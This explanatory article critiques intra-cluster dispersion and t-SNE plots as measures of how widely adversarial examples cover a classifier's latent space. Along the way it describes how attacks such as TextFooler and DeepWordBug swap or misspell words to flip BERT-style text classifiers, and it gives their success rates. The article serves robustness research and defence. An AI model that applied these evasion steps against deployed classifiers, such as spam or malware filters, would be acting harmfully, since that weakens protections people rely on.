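# Intra-cluster dispersion and t-SNE as measures of how widely adversarial examples cover a classifier's latent space

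## What does it mean for adversarial examples to cover a latent space?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. An adversarial example is an input that an attack has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. An attack can produce thousands of these examples, and one way to study it is to look at the vectors that one of the classifier's inner layers computes for them. Researchers have used two diagnostics to tell whether these vectors are far apart or clustered in a few places. Intra-cluster dispersion is a score that adds up the distances between the examples and their average, and t-SNE is a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat page. A defender usually also wants to know whether the examples reach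 the places where the classifier is weak, and whether training on them would make it harder to fool.

### From a sentence to a class

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) uses the three-word review "poorly executed comedy" as an illustration. A text classifier splits the review into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every vector using the others. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the language model BERT with 12 such layers and vectors of 768 numbers. To get one vector for the whole sentence, practitioners usually average the vectors or take the one at a designated position.

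A chosen inner layer of the classifier assigns each input, such as a sentence, a latent vector z. The latent space is the space of these vectors, so anyone making a claim about it has to name the layer. The feature space is the space of the input vectors themselves, before any layer of the model. For a malware detector, an input vector could be a list of measurements taken from the file.

The final part of the model turns z into one score per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the review gets 0.91 for negative and 0.09 for positive. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, it lies where both probabilities equal one half. If each score is a weighted sum of the entries of z, say w₁·z + b₁ for negative and w₂·z + b₂ for positive, the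 boundary consists of every z for which

(w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂) = 0,

which is a flat sheet through the latent space. If more layers stand between z and the scores, the sheet can bend.

### Flipping the prediction

An attack is a procedure that searches for changes to an input that make the classifier go wrong. TextFooler, an attack built by Jin and colleagues, needs only the model's output probabilities. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct class falls. Suppose removing "poorly" lowers the negative score from 0.91 to 0.55, while removing "comedy" lowers it only to 0.89. TextFooler would then try to replace "poorly" first. It considers up to 50 close synonyms and discards those that have a different part of speech or that, by a second model's estimate, change the meaning of the sentence too much. If a remaining candidate flips the prediction, the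 attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the correct class's probability most and goes on to the next word. Dyrmishi and colleagues give "faintly executed comedy" as a possible result. In the latent space, the review has moved from z to a new point on the other side of the boundary.

An altered input is an adversarial example only if the classifier's prediction changes when it shouldn't. Changing "poorly" to "brilliantly" does not produce one, because the prediction ought to change. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, set three conditions: the model F classifies the original x correctly, so F(x) = y; it misclassifies the altered version x′, so F(x′) ≠ y; and a person could not perceive the difference between x and x′. The last condition has to be looser for text, since a reader can see that a word has changed. Jin and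 colleagues instead require that people still give the text the same label, that its meaning survives and that the language stays natural. "Faintly executed comedy" probably passes as a negative review, though it is odd English, and judgements of this kind are the least precise part of the definition.

Many altered inputs fail in the opposite way, by not changing the prediction. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a spam filter on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and reached 98.75% accuracy on ordinary messages. They then made fixed edits to a few spam messages, swapping characters for lookalikes ("netw0rk cust0mer"), inserting stray spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. In most of the examples they display, the spam probability changed only modestly, and none of the predictions flipped. The edits changed the messages' latent representations but didn't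 move them across the decision boundary. The edits were not optimised against the filter, as they would be in an attack, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the filter would resist TextFooler.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack, and it is defined only relative to that attack. On one set of film reviews, Jin and colleagues' BERT model had 86.0% accuracy before TextFooler and 11.5% after it. The attack succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that the model had originally classified correctly. Figures from two papers may not be comparable, even when they use the same name for the measure, because papers use different denominators. Dyrmishi and colleagues take the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly, while Chai and colleagues describe an after-attack accuracy that also counts inputs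 the model had wrong before the attack.

### Why a defender cares where the examples land

Hardening means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In one form, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as adversarial training, the developer generates new examples throughout the training run. Dyrmishi and colleagues list two simpler forms. One retrains the model on the original data plus one batch of adversarial examples. The other, fine-tuning, trains the model normally for some rounds and then on adversarial examples. All three forms use many examples, so the computation needed to generate each one matters.

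The time needed to generate adversarial examples depends heavily on whether the attack is realistic. A realistic attack produces outputs that obey the rules of the domain, such as readable text or malware that still runs, while an unrealistic one ignores those rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a modest gap for text, with TextFooler taking 0.7 seconds per example and an attack that garbles characters taking 0.15. For malware, a realistic attack took 45.3 seconds per example and an unrealistic one took 0.002. Generating 100,000 malware examples one after another would therefore take about 52 days with the realistic attack and a little over three minutes with the unrealistic one.

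Dyrmishi's blog post *From Testing to Defenses* explains when hardening a model against an attack that takes little compute could also protect it against one that takes much more. Retraining a detector on malicious files that evaded it shifts the decision boundary until those files fall on the correct side again. Examples from the low-compute attack can stand in for the others if they expose the same weak points in the boundary; otherwise, retraining fixes the wrong part of it.

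There are good reasons to expect different attacks to land in different parts of the latent space. DeepWordBug, the character-garbling attack introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), misspells the words that matter most to the prediction, changing "heart" to "herat", for example. Many models of that time used a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. Such a model treats "herat" and "haert" as the same input, so many misspellings could collapse onto a few points in the latent space. TextFooler's synonyms are less likely to collapse this way because most are dictionary words with their own vectors. The argument is weaker for BERT and its relatives, which break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so for those models the spread has to be measured.

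Adversarial training sometimes protects a model only against the kind of attack it trained on. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this on rerankers, which are models that score how well a passage answers a search query. Training on character and word edits raised the average number of edits that an attack of the same type tried from 122 to 270, with a cap of 512. The same training didn't help against an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence, whose success rate went from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2% but made the model slightly easier to fool with character and word edits. Tamber and colleagues did not map where the examples lay in the latent space, so their result fits the idea of separate weak points but doesn't prove it.

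### Spread and coverage

Spread is how far apart the examples lie, whatever region they occupy. Coverage is how much of a stated target region has an example close by. To compute spread one needs the examples and a way of measuring distance. Coverage also needs a region R and a radius r that settles what "close" means:

coverage = the share of R that lies within distance r of at least one example.

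The expression is undefined without R. Researchers often overlook this. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for instance, take a larger spread to confirm that one attack's examples "cover more of the latent space". The examples may do so, but that is a separate claim from saying that they are more spread out.

Coverage depends heavily on which region is measured, as a toy example shows. A two-dimensional latent space is divided into a grid ten squares wide and ten high. The decision boundary runs vertically up the middle, with the original reviews on the left. A low-effort attack pushes five reviews across the boundary into the column of squares just to its right, one in each of rows 1 to 5. A square counts as covered if it contains an adversarial example.

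- Of the whole sheet, the attack covers 5 squares in 100, or 5%.
- Of the band just past the boundary, which is ten squares, it covers 50%.
- If a costly attack reaches rows 2 to 5 of the same column, the cheap attack covers 100% of that area. If the costly attack reaches rows 5 to 9 instead, the figure is 20%.

The five examples have not moved, and neither has their spread.

Spread can also rise while coverage falls. If three of the five examples are in row 1 and the other two are in row 10, the average gap between two examples grows from 2 rows to 5.4. But coverage of the band drops from 50% to 20%, because the examples now occupy two of its squares instead of five.

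### Which region?

The whole latent space is the least useful candidate for the region to cover, although the phrase "cover the latent space" suggests it. Cutting each axis of a 768-dimensional space once gives 2⁷⁶⁸ compartments, a number with more than 230 digits, and no attack could put examples in more than a tiny fraction of them. Most compartments would also be irrelevant, because no sentence that anyone would write produces a vector there.

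A band along the decision boundary makes more sense as the region to cover, since a small change can flip the prediction only where the boundary is near. In *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) set out to generate images on or very close to the boundary, scattered over the borders between a class and all the other classes. To encourage the scattering, they rewarded their generator when the runner-up classes were spread evenly across the samples. This reward distinguishes a border with "cat" from a border with "truck", but not one end of the "cat" border from the other, and a model with two classes has only one border. Parts of the band may also be unreachable by any realistic input.

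The area reached by another attack is the most concrete choice. An evaluator worried about TextFooler can run it on a sample of reviews, record where its examples land, and count how many have a DeepWordBug example nearby. The result depends on which attack is being covered. In the toy case, the faster attack covers everything that the slower attack reaches in rows 2 to 5, while the slower attack covers only four of the faster attack's five squares. The comparison also requires some examples from the slower attack, though perhaps far fewer than hardening would. Its weakness is that an attacker may use a different method. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

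Ideally, a defender would cover the vulnerable region, which is every place in the latent space where a realistic attack can put an input that fools the model. Nobody has a full list of these places. The boundary band is likely to include places outside the vulnerable region, and the area reached by one known attack is likely to miss parts of it.

### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that an attack "covers the latent space well" could be making any of three claims.

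One meaning of coverage is that the adversarial examples are spread out in the latent space. We can check this using only the distances between their latent vectors.

Another claim is that the adversarial examples cover the vulnerable region. The toy case shows why examples can be spread out without covering it. Testing this claim requires a proxy for the region as well as a radius.

The last claim is that training on the examples makes the model robust. This claim is about the hardened model rather than the original. Hardening adjusts the layers that produce the latent vectors, so "poorly executed comedy" may have a different position afterwards, and a map of the original latent space can become inaccurate. The test is to harden the model, attack it again and measure its robust accuracy. Distance in the original latent space is at best a rough guide to the outcome, since training can affect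 inputs unlike the training examples. When Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models, which score chatbots' answers, on only inserted sentences, character and word attacks also became harder, with the average number of edits rising from 98 to 163. The same training had not protected their rerankers against these attacks.

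## How is intra-cluster dispersion computed, and what changes the number?

Intra-cluster dispersion reduces the latent vectors of one attack's adversarial examples to a single number. Dyrmishi and colleagues define it as the sum of the distances from the examples to their centroid, which is the average of their vectors. For n examples with latent vectors z₁ to zₙ, the centroid is

c = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

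and the score is

D = ‖z₁ − c‖ + ‖z₂ − c‖ + … + ‖zₙ − c‖,

where ‖z − c‖ stands for the distance between z and c. The "cluster" in the name is simply the set of examples that one attack produced, whether or not they form a visible group.

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues took the vectors from the last hidden layer of the clean (not yet hardened) model. They computed a separate score for each attack and each class, so one number describes, for instance, the examples that TextFooler made from positive reviews. They measured distances between the full latent vectors, before t-SNE reduced them to two dimensions, so the plot's distortions don't affect the score.

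Dyrmishi and colleagues don't say which distance they use for the dispersion score, and Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis repeats the definition without naming one. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the most likely reading, because they use it to measure how far an attack moves an input. They may also have squared the distances, as clustering software often does, and that would change how to interpret the published scores, which run into the hundreds of thousands. If a score of 200,000 came from 4,000 examples, the average example would be 50 units from the centroid using plain distances, but a typical example would be only about 7 units away if the distances were squared. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many examples each score includes, so a reader can't work out the average under either reading.

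### Mean distance and squared distance

Dividing D by n gives the mean distance to the centroid. Squaring each distance before adding gives a third version:

Q = ‖z₁ − c‖² + ‖z₂ − c‖² + … + ‖zₙ − c‖².

Q is a special case of inertia, the quantity that k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into K groups, is designed to minimise. *Clustering*, a guide to the clustering tools in the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, defines inertia as the sum of squared distances from each point to the nearest group centroid. With only one group, inertia equals Q. According to the guide, inertia is not normalised, so lower values are better and zero is the best, but there is otherwise no fixed scale. D and Q have the same limitation, because zero means that all the examples are at one point, but no particular value means "well spread".

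Q is easier to analyse than D, because it can be rewritten in two ways. One uses the covariance matrix, a table that records how each pair of coordinates varies together across the examples. The entries on its diagonal are the variances of the single coordinates, and their sum is the trace of the matrix. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from an example to the centroid is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Adding these up over all n examples, each coordinate contributes n times its variance. Therefore

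Q = n × trace of the covariance matrix.

(This takes the variance as an average over n. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, and then the multiplier is n − 1 too.)

The other identity removes the centroid altogether. Write uᵢ for zᵢ − c, the position of example i relative to the centroid. The u's add up to zero, because c is the average. For any two examples,

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² = ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ‖² − 2 uᵢ·uⱼ.

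Now add this up over every i and every j. The first term gives nQ and so does the second. The last term gives −2 times the product of the sum of the u's with itself, which is zero. The total is 2nQ, but it counts each pair twice, so

Q = (sum of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² over all pairs) / n.

Both identities help explain why Q measures spread but is a poor guide to coverage. The trace ignores the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, which describe how the coordinates vary together, so a thin line of examples and a round cloud can have the same Q. Long distances contribute most to the sum over pairs, but coverage depends on the short ones.

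### Three sets of points

Three small sets of points in the plane show how the versions differ. Each has its centroid at (0,0).

- Set A has one point at each of (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1).
- Set B is set A with every point doubled.
- Set C has two points at (3,0) and two at (−3,0).

| Set | Points | Places occupied | Sum of distances (D) | Mean distance | Sum of squares (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
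| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 36 |

Set B has twice the score of set A, although its points are in exactly the same places. Real attacks can produce such duplicates. If the model treats all the misspellings as the same unknown word, ten misspelled versions of one review add ten identical points to the latent space. Each copy raises the sum unless it is at the centroid.

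The sum also grows with the number of examples when none of them are duplicates. Suppose two attacks each try to alter 1,000 reviews. One fools the classifier on 900 of them and the other on 600, and in both cases the examples are on average 10 units from their centroid. The sums are 9,000 and 6,000, so the first attack appears 50% more dispersed only because it succeeded more often. Adding an example can never lower D or Q, which gives more successful attacks an advantage. The mean distance is 10 for both attacks, so using it removes this advantage.

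The mean has a different problem: it can be large even when the points cover little of the space. Set C has a mean distance of 3, three times that of set A, yet its points occupy only two places instead of four. Points scattered evenly over a disc of radius 4.5 would also have a mean distance of 3, because the average distance from the centre of a disc is two thirds of its radius. If each point covers the area within 1 unit of it, set C covers about 10% of that disc, whereas enough scattered points would cover all of it.

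Moving the two clumps of set C inwards to (1,0) and (−1,0) makes it indistinguishable from set A under all three versions. Both sets then have a sum of 4, a mean of 1 and a sum of squares of 4.

Squaring also changes how large a difference looks. Set C is three times as dispersed as set A by D, and nine times by Q. If all of one attack's distances are 20% longer than another's, its Q is 44% higher. A percentage gap between two scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the distances were squared.

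### Scale and choice of layer

The scale of a latent space is arbitrary. Multiplying every latent vector by 10 multiplies D by 10 and Q by 100. Dividing the final layer's weights by 10 then restores the original class scores, so the model makes the same predictions and is just as easy to fool. Two models can therefore behave identically but have very different dispersion scores, so it is risky to compare raw dispersion scores between models, or for one model before and after hardening.

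Comparing two attacks on the same layer of the same model, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem. Scaling every coordinate by c multiplies both attacks' mean distances by c, or their scores by c² if the score is Q, so the ratio between the attacks doesn't change. But stretching a single coordinate can reverse their ranking. Suppose one attack puts its examples at (2,0) and (−2,0), and another puts them at (0,3) and (0,−3). The mean distances from the center are 2 and 3. Doubling the first coordinate and halving its weights in the final layer leaves the predictions unchanged, but the mean distances become 4 and 3, so the first attack now has the larger dispersion.

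The choice of layer can have an even larger effect, because each layer may discard some differences between inputs and enlarge others. A layer that kept only the first coordinate would reduce set A to the values 1, −1, 0 and 0, and D would fall from 4 to 2. It would leave set C's score at 12.

The last hidden layer is a reasonable choice for studying the decision boundary, because the classifier's output scores depend directly on it. However, an attack with a high dispersion score there may not have a high one in the middle of the model. Dispersion also depends on how word vectors are turned into a sentence vector. Averaging over all the words dilutes a change to one word in a long review, while the vector at a designated position may respond to it more strongly.

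### Outliers and dominant directions

A few extreme examples can account for most of the score. If 98 examples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, adding one at (50,0) and one at (−50,0) raises the sum of distances to the centroid from 98 to 198. Those two examples contribute about half of the new sum, and 98% of the sum of squared distances. The mean distance is nearly 2, although every example is either 1 or 50 from the centroid. The median distance is still 1, so reporting it alongside the mean would reveal the problem.

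A few coordinates can also contribute a disproportionate share of the dispersion. In text embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to words or sentences, a few directions often vary much more than the others. Suppose that 3 of 768 coordinates have a variance of 100 and the remaining 765 have a variance of 1. The trace is 300 + 765 = 1,065, and the three coordinates supply 28% of it. An attack that disturbs those three coordinates more than another attack does will probably get the higher score.

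The directions that dominate the dispersion may have little to do with the classification. If the final layer computes weighted sums, a direction affects the prediction only when its weights differ between the two classes. An attack could spread its examples widely along a direction that reflects, say, review length, while reaching only a short stretch of the decision boundary. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant adds little to the dispersion, because subtracting the centroid removes most of it.

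An evaluator can check for this by listing the variance of each coordinate, or by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the score. But rescaling gives coordinates that hardly vary, and may contain mostly noise, as much influence as the rest.

### Distances in high dimensions

Intuitions from two-dimensional drawings are unreliable in 768 dimensions. Suppose each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. In two dimensions, the average distance to the centroid is about 1.25, and individual distances vary a lot, with some examples very near the centroid. In 768 dimensions, the average is about 27.7, and roughly 95% of the distances are between 26.3 and 29.1. Almost all the examples are in a thin shell, and the region around the centroid is empty.

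The score therefore depends on the width of the layer. Under the same assumptions, a layer with 1,024 coordinates would give a mean distance about 15% larger than one with 768, even if the attack behaved the same way.

A more serious consequence is that the score barely changes when examples bunch together at a few scattered locations. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 examples in a 768-dimensional space. If each is at a different random location, the mean distance to the centroid is about 27.7. If they collapse onto ten random locations, with 100 examples at each, it is about 26.3, so losing 99% of the distinct locations lowers the score by only 5%. Distances vary more for real latent vectors, whose coordinates depend on one another, but a small gap in dispersion could still hide a large difference in how many locations the examples occupy.

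The scikit-learn guide also notes that Euclidean distances become inflated in very high dimensions. To reduce this problem for k-means, it suggests first running a method such as principal component analysis, which can replace the coordinates with the few directions along which the data vary most. For adversarial examples, this could make the previous problem worse, because it keeps those directions whether or not they affect the prediction.

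### The spread of the original inputs

Much of the spread among adversarial examples comes from the inputs that the attack started with. Film reviews differ in length, topic and tone, so their latent vectors are already some distance apart before the attack. If an attack shifted all of these vectors by the same amount in the same direction, the centroid would shift with them, so the distances to it and the dispersion score would be the same as for the original reviews.

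More generally, an attack moves review i from zᵢ to zᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the shift in the latent space. The variance of each coordinate after the attack is the variance of the originals, plus the variance of the shifts, plus twice the covariance between the two. Only the last two terms depend on how the attack moves the reviews. The score after an attack therefore doesn't show how much spread the attack added unless the originals' score is also reported.

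The covariance term can be negative, in which case an attack may reduce the spread. Suppose three reviews are 1, 3 and 5 units from a flat decision boundary, and an attack moves each one just past it. Their spread in the direction across the boundary disappears. An attack that overshoots the boundary by a different amount for each review would keep more of that spread and could get a higher score without reaching any more of the boundary. TextFooler can overshoot like this because it changes whole words.

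Two attacks may also succeed on different reviews. If one fools the classifier mainly on lukewarm reviews near the boundary and the other also succeeds on enthusiastic ones, the second attack starts from a more varied set. Computing both scores only on the reviews where both attacks succeeded removes this difference.

Dyrmishi and colleagues score each class separately, which deals with a related problem. If the two clumps in set C came from positive and negative reviews, a pooled score would be 12 entirely because of the gap between the classes, while the separate scores would both be zero.

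### Other scores with "dispersion" in the name

The sum of squares for a pooled set always splits into a within-group part and a between-group part. Two other measures use these parts and are easily confused with intra-cluster dispersion.

The Calinski-Harabasz index rates how well a set of points divides into groups. scikit-learn's *calinski_harabasz_score* defines it as a ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster dispersion. Lightning AI's *Calinski Harabasz Score*, the documentation of another software tool, gives the full formula for n points in k groups:

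index = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)].

B is the sum of squared distances from each group's centroid to the overall centroid, with each group weighted by its size. W is the sum of squared distances from the points to their own group's centroid, so it equals Q computed for each group and added up.

Because W is in the denominator, wider spread within the groups lowers the index. Splitting set A into two pairs of neighbouring points gives B = 2 and W = 2, so the index is 2. Four points at (3,1), (3,−1), (−3,1) and (−3,−1), split into left and right pairs, give B = 36 and W = 4, so the index is 18. The higher value indicates clumps that are better separated relative to their width. It doesn't mean that an attack's examples spread more widely. The index also needs at least two groups, whereas intra-cluster dispersion treats the examples as one group.

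Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, use the name "Dispersion Score" for a measure of the distance between classes. They wanted to estimate how accurate an image classifier is on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures when nobody has labelled them. Their method sorts the pictures by the class that the model predicts, finds the centroid of each class in the latent space and computes

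Dispersion Score = log[B / (k − 1)].

If the two clumps in set C were two predicted classes, this score would be log 36, or about 3.6, while the intra-cluster dispersion of each class would be zero. The number of images also affects this score, since duplicating every image doubles B and adds log 2. This didn't distort the main comparison, because every set of degraded images contained 10,000 images.

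Xie and colleagues also tested a within-class measure, which they call compactness:

compactness = −log[W / (n − k)].

Adding the two scores gives the logarithm of the Calinski-Harabasz index. Only the between-class score, called the Dispersion Score, was useful. On degraded versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a straight line fitted to the Dispersion Score accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' error, averaged over three networks. The other score, compactness, was largely unrelated to error in the network for which it was plotted.

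Compactness is more similar to Dyrmishi and colleagues' score than the Dispersion Score is, since it also measures distances to a centroid within one group. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that within-group spread is a good indicator of a classifier's performance. But the evidence is indirect, because the images had ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and even the Dispersion Score predicted accuracy poorly when Xie and colleagues used adversarial images instead.

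## What does a t-SNE plot of adversarial examples show, and what does it distort?

A dispersion score reduces thousands of adversarial examples to one number, and it can't distinguish two distant clumps from an even scatter. A plot should show the difference, but vectors with 768 coordinates can't be plotted directly. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives each vector a position in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, and many researchers, including Dyrmishi and colleagues, have since applied it to latent vectors.

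Each dot on the plot is one input. Its colour usually marks its class or the attack that produced it, but t-SNE does not use the colours to place the dots. The axes have no units, and rotating the plot does not change what it shows.

### How the algorithm places the dots

The algorithm starts from distances in the latent space. For each example i, it turns the distance to every other example j into a probability:

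p(j|i) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²) over all k other than i).

The numerator is a Gaussian centred on example i, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe p(j|i) as the probability of picking j as a neighbour of i. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly this probability falls with distance. If an example has just two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, and a bandwidth of 1, the numerators are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

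Every example has its own bandwidth, which the user controls indirectly through a setting called perplexity. The perplexity of example i's probabilities is

2^H, where H = −(sum of p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) over all j).

H is the Shannon entropy, which is high when many neighbours have similar probabilities. If 30 neighbours each had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with substantial probability. In the two-neighbour example it is 1.61 rather than 2, because the nearer neighbour has most of the probability. The user picks one perplexity for the whole data set, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until example i has that perplexity. The bandwidth σᵢ is therefore smaller for examples in crowded regions than for those in sparse ones.

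The probabilities may not agree in both directions. A remote example i may have j as its nearest neighbour, while j has many neighbours closer than i. The algorithm therefore combines the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n,

where n is the number of examples. With this formula, the values of pᵢⱼ for any one example add up to at least 1/(2n), however remote it is, so every example has some influence on the layout.

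On the page, example i has a position yᵢ, and the similarity of two dots comes from a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (sum of (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹ over all pairs k, l).

This is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the source of the "t" in the name. It has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it falls more slowly at long distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room to reproduce the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. To draw short distances accurately, the algorithm has to place moderately distant points too far apart. With Gaussian similarities, the many small attractions between these points would then pull everything into the middle. Before normalisation, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about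 2.1 units on the page under the Gaussian used by t-SNE's predecessor, and about 10 units under the t-distribution. The method therefore stretches moderate distances by design, which helps create the white gaps between groups.

Finally, the algorithm looks for positions that make the q's resemble the p's. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs,

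which is zero only if every q equals its p. Starting from a small random cloud, the algorithm moves the dots step by step in the direction that lowers KL. Two dots attract each other when pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel each other when it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps. The procedure can settle on a layout that no small move would improve but that is not the best one overall, so different starting clouds can lead to different plots.

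Drawing true neighbours far apart raises KL much more than drawing distant examples close together. A neighbouring pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the sum. A distant pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 adds −0.02, so it raises KL only indirectly, by leaving less similarity for other pairs.

### Shortening the vectors first

Researchers often run principal component analysis (PCA) before t-SNE. Keeping only the first 30 components, the directions along which the data vary most, reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components in all their experiments to speed up the distance calculations and remove some noise, and they thought this distorted the distances only slightly.

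The damage may be greater for latent vectors. In the earlier example, three of a layer's coordinates have a variance of 100 and the other 765 have a variance of 1. The first 30 components would keep the three high-variance coordinates and 27 of the others, accounting for 327 of the total variance of 1,065, or 31%. If the classifier's decision depended on one of the 738 discarded directions, PCA would erase the difference between a review and its adversarial version before t-SNE began.

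PCA can also set the starting layout for t-SNE, with the first two components replacing random positions. This discards nothing from the latent vectors, but it can affect where the groups end up.

### Why dispersion disappears

The adjustable bandwidth makes a t-SNE plot a poor guide to spread. Suppose the two neighbours in the earlier example move to distances 10 and 20. With a bandwidth of 1, the nearer one would get practically all the probability and the perplexity would drop to 1. To bring it back to 1.61, the algorithm raises the bandwidth to 10. The exponents become −100/200 and −400/200, which are −0.5 and −2 as before, so the probabilities are again 0.82 and 0.18.

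The same thing happens to whole clusters. Suppose two attacks each produce an isolated cluster of 200 examples, with the same shape but with every distance in the second ten times as long. With a perplexity of 30, every bandwidth in the second cluster is also ten times as large, so the probabilities match and t-SNE can draw both clusters at the same size. Yet the second attack's sum of distances to the centroid is ten times the first's. The clusters must be far enough apart that no example has neighbours in the other cluster, and the perplexity must be well below 200, because otherwise the bandwidths would grow until they reached across the gap.

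Wattenberg and colleagues warned readers in a 2016 essay in the online journal Distill not to attach meaning to the size of a cluster on a t-SNE plot. Comparing the spread of two separate plots is also unreliable, because multiplying every latent vector by ten leaves the t-SNE optimization problem unchanged. Plots for two attacks can therefore look equally spread out whatever their dispersion scores are.

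*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged. The numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. For example, if a point has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4 and the bandwidth is 1, their probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 96 to both squared distances puts the neighbours at distances of 9.85 and 10, almost equally far away, but their probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18.

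Suppose an attack moved every review the same distance s in the latent space, with each shift at right angles to all the others and to the differences between the original reviews. By Pythagoras, every squared distance between reviews would grow by 2s². The t-SNE solutions would be the same as for the original reviews, however large s was, but the sum of squares would rise by (n − 1)s². Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so an attack that added moderate, unsystematic noise might have roughly this effect.

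The most extreme case is a set of 100 copies of one adversarial example. The squared distances between the copies are all zero, and adding the same constant to each gives the distances for 100 examples that are equally far apart. The first set occupies one location and the second occupies 100, but t-SNE has the same solutions for both.

Bergam and colleagues used the property to prove that nobody can infer the strength of clusters in the data from the clusters on the plot. They measured strength with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If every distance within a cluster is 1 and every distance between clusters is 10, the score is 0.9. Adding 9,900 to each squared distance raises a to about 99.5 and b to 100, so the score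 falls to about 0.005, but the t-SNE solutions stay the same.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor version of a data set measuring gene activity in 2,638 cells. The impostor had much weaker clusters, but its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact equivalence, but in a test on 1,000 artificial points in 100 dimensions, data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

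Nearly identical data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got very different plots. They chose these changes to cause trouble, as they did the impostor, so the results prove that such distortions can happen but not how often they happen with a real classifier's latent vectors. Still, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, as they were for the thin shell of examples in the section on dispersion. The scaling example requires only clusters of different widths.

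### Outliers and central points

Outliers can inflate intra-cluster dispersion yet be hard to see on a t-SNE plot. Two extreme examples out of 100 can double the sum of distances to the centroid. The same two may not stand out on the plot, because the perplexity setting gives even a very remote example a full set of neighbours, and the algorithm tends to place it near some of them.

Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a t-SNE plot of a large data set, the gap between one dot and all the others can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot (or 3.3 units, if that width is less than 1). In practice they seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, while a plot of the first two principal components mostly kept them apart.

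Points near the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than remote ones. In the earlier case of 768 independent coordinates, each example is about 28 units from the centre, but two random examples are about 39 units apart. A single point at the centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every example. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. After they added one point at the mean, the clusters were no longer visible.

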